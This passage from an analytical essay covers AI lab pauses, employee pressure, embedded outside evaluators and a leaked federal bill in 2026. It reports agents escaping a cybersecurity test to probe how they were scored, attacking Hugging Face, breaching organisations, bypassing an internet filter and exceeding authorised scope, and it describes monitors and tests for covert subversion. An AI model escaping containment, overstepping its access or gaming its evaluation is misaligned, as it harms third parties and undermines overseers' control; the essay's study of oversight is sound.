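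Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be, and that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of them. GovAI came to a similar view after an initially negative reaction. It had never thought a pause likely, and it prefers an honest weak commitment to a strong one that the company won't keep. It also suggests modest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would have protected researchers from the kind of budget decisions that left OpenAI's Superalignment team short of resources, without requiring Anthropic to stop training anything.

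### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

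Both companies' leaders responded by stopping some work.

| Date announced or reported | What stopped | For how long | Basis of the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Not specified | OpenAI's statement, reported by Reuters |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models in preparation for release | Two weeks | OpenAI's statement |
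| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI's statement |
| 31 August | Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic's statement |
| By 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | OpenAI's report on its incidents |
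| 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Although OpenAI's chief executive normally has the final say over safeguards, these accounts present the pauses as company decisions, so it is unclear which executives argued for or against them.

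The August pauses were real but short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. A few weeks gave staff time to add monitoring to existing systems, but hardly enough to redesign one. The pause still did more than the old promises had, because nobody had to show that a formal threshold had been crossed before work stopped. Anthropic's pause seems to have been discretionary too. Zvi had promised in the spring to admit his mistake if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. Several weeks without some of its training environments probably doesn't meet that standard, though Anthropic hasn't published what the pause cost.

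OpenAI's September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both could have contributed. The earlier pause had evidently not fixed the problem, because the 20 September incident happened less than a month after the largest run restarted.

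It is also unclear when this work resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn, which it could hardly have done without testing and running a highly capable model with tools, so at least part of the pause had ended by then.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of leadership giving up a product. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent with this fault, told to repair one program, might use a password it finds to change another. In 2025 OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o because its measured results were good and the objections were based on impressions. The objection to Astra was a test result, and it concerned a fault that had already caused public incidents, which made it much easier for an executive to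 act on.

OpenAI had a successor on sale within months of shelving one version. Whether customers got a safer model depends on how fully OpenAI repaired the fault in GPT-6.1, and the release date doesn't show that.

### What moved the leaders

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times and based on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies, staff afterwards compared notes in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff set out to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

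That Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis also supported the call. Earlier in the week Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who were there.

OpenAI paused training in August and Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, both before Coxon resigned, so the September campaign cannot explain those two decisions. The broad pause in September followed another escape. Incidents are therefore the most likely direct cause of each decision. Staff pressure may still have made leaders more willing to act, because employees at the main laboratories had been meeting to discuss the danger since July.

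Employees have more influence over this kind of decision than their formal powers suggest. Few people can train or study the most capable models, and those who leave a company may join a competitor. Wiblin, in a podcast essay on how to hold AI companies to account, argues that the companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the Coalition, urged those who remained to consider how to use that leverage. Employees have less leverage when they object to a single contract or budget, as Google's researchers found when they opposed its Pentagon deal.

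Leaders had financial reasons both to pause and to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year. A pause reduces the growth a company can promise investors, but so does a model that attacks another business shortly before the sale. A brief, well-publicised pause might reassure investors. No published account shows an executive making this calculation, so the motive is plausible but not established.

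Competition law may explain why the companies stopped separately. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, since regulators could treat such a deal as a conspiracy to restrict supply. A company that pauses alone avoids this risk but bears all the disadvantages of pausing. Fear of Chinese developers, which have released competitive models, also discourages a long pause, because they could continue even if all the American companies agreed to stop.

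These pressures fit what happened fairly well. Leaders stopped specific work for days or weeks when an incident gave them a reason that was hard to dispute, but they made any longer slowdown conditional on what others did. Altman's statement to his staff and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contain nearly the same condition.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay included one measure that did not depend on rivals, a pledge that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. These outside assessors work inside a developer, and Anthropic would give them roughly the same access to its internal models, records and staff as employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

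Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October but withheld its model architectures. Version 3.0 had described broader access for outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, who would see everything except what Anthropic had to remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Those reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic, and could publish criticism of the company but not its confidential information. However, Anthropic only has to commission such a review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. In February it said its models did not yet require one.

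OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from a post by Zvi, who quotes the companies' announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and statements by staff need confirmation |
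| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

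Apollo's work is the most ambitious. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If all four hold, they support one another. For instance, finding no attempts in internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected them, so Apollo's conclusion about the third claim depends partly on the fourth.

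OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if the logs confirm it or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and the right to report a refusal gives Apollo some leverage. But the rule is least helpful when staff know something that the records don't show.

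METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the selected training run, and will see the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors from that run. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The scope of a second, broader study of the monitors has not yet been agreed. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests some independence.

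Zvi welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he denies that the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's discussion takes place, and can speak only to certain employees. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An outside assessor with that job might have noticed before July that the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the riskiest tests.

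The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn also see the terms as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Employees don't usually negotiate a new scope before each question. Balesni is in a dispute with the company, but his point is easy to check against the published terms.

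OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it must balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Those are substantial concessions after a leak. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention Altman's earlier promise.

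The accord sets a lower standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". By measuring itself against the accord, OpenAI can truthfully report progress while giving assessors much less access than an employee has.

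### Who could halt a training run by law

If no company can risk pausing alone, the obvious remedy is a government that can stop all of them. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which recommends that outside bodies decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Anthropic also privately circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. Critics found that the bill would make a government-ordered pause difficult.

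Under the draft, as Wiblin describes it, only the Secretary of Commerce could seek an order to halt training, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator's opinion. An order would last 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again for each renewal, so it would have to win about four times to stop a training run for six months.

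The standard of imminence is another difficulty. Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as a "present or impending" danger. Karnofsky's account of the biological evidence suggests that such a danger might be hard to prove, since Anthropic could not determine in nine months whether the risk from its own models was high.

The draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or obtain independent evaluations, which would cancel much of the existing law in California, New York and Illinois. It lists the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose, but the leaked text does not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law. States would therefore technically keep the power, though Wiblin doubts the drafters intended this.

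Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Wiblin criticises the bill but also makes a substantial argument for it. He argues that officials who had tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers over two contract terms could use a broad power to halt training as leverage for political concessions. A high standard of proof and an independent judge would protect every developer from that, including careful ones.

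This is a better reason to limit the Commerce Secretary than to take powers away from the states. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general bring cases before the same court, under the same standard of proof, so that a hostile or indifferent administration could not block every attempt. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the clauses on state law to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers have a way to shut their models down. As Wiblin reads the planned changes, a state could require a company to install an off switch but could not order the company to use the switch.
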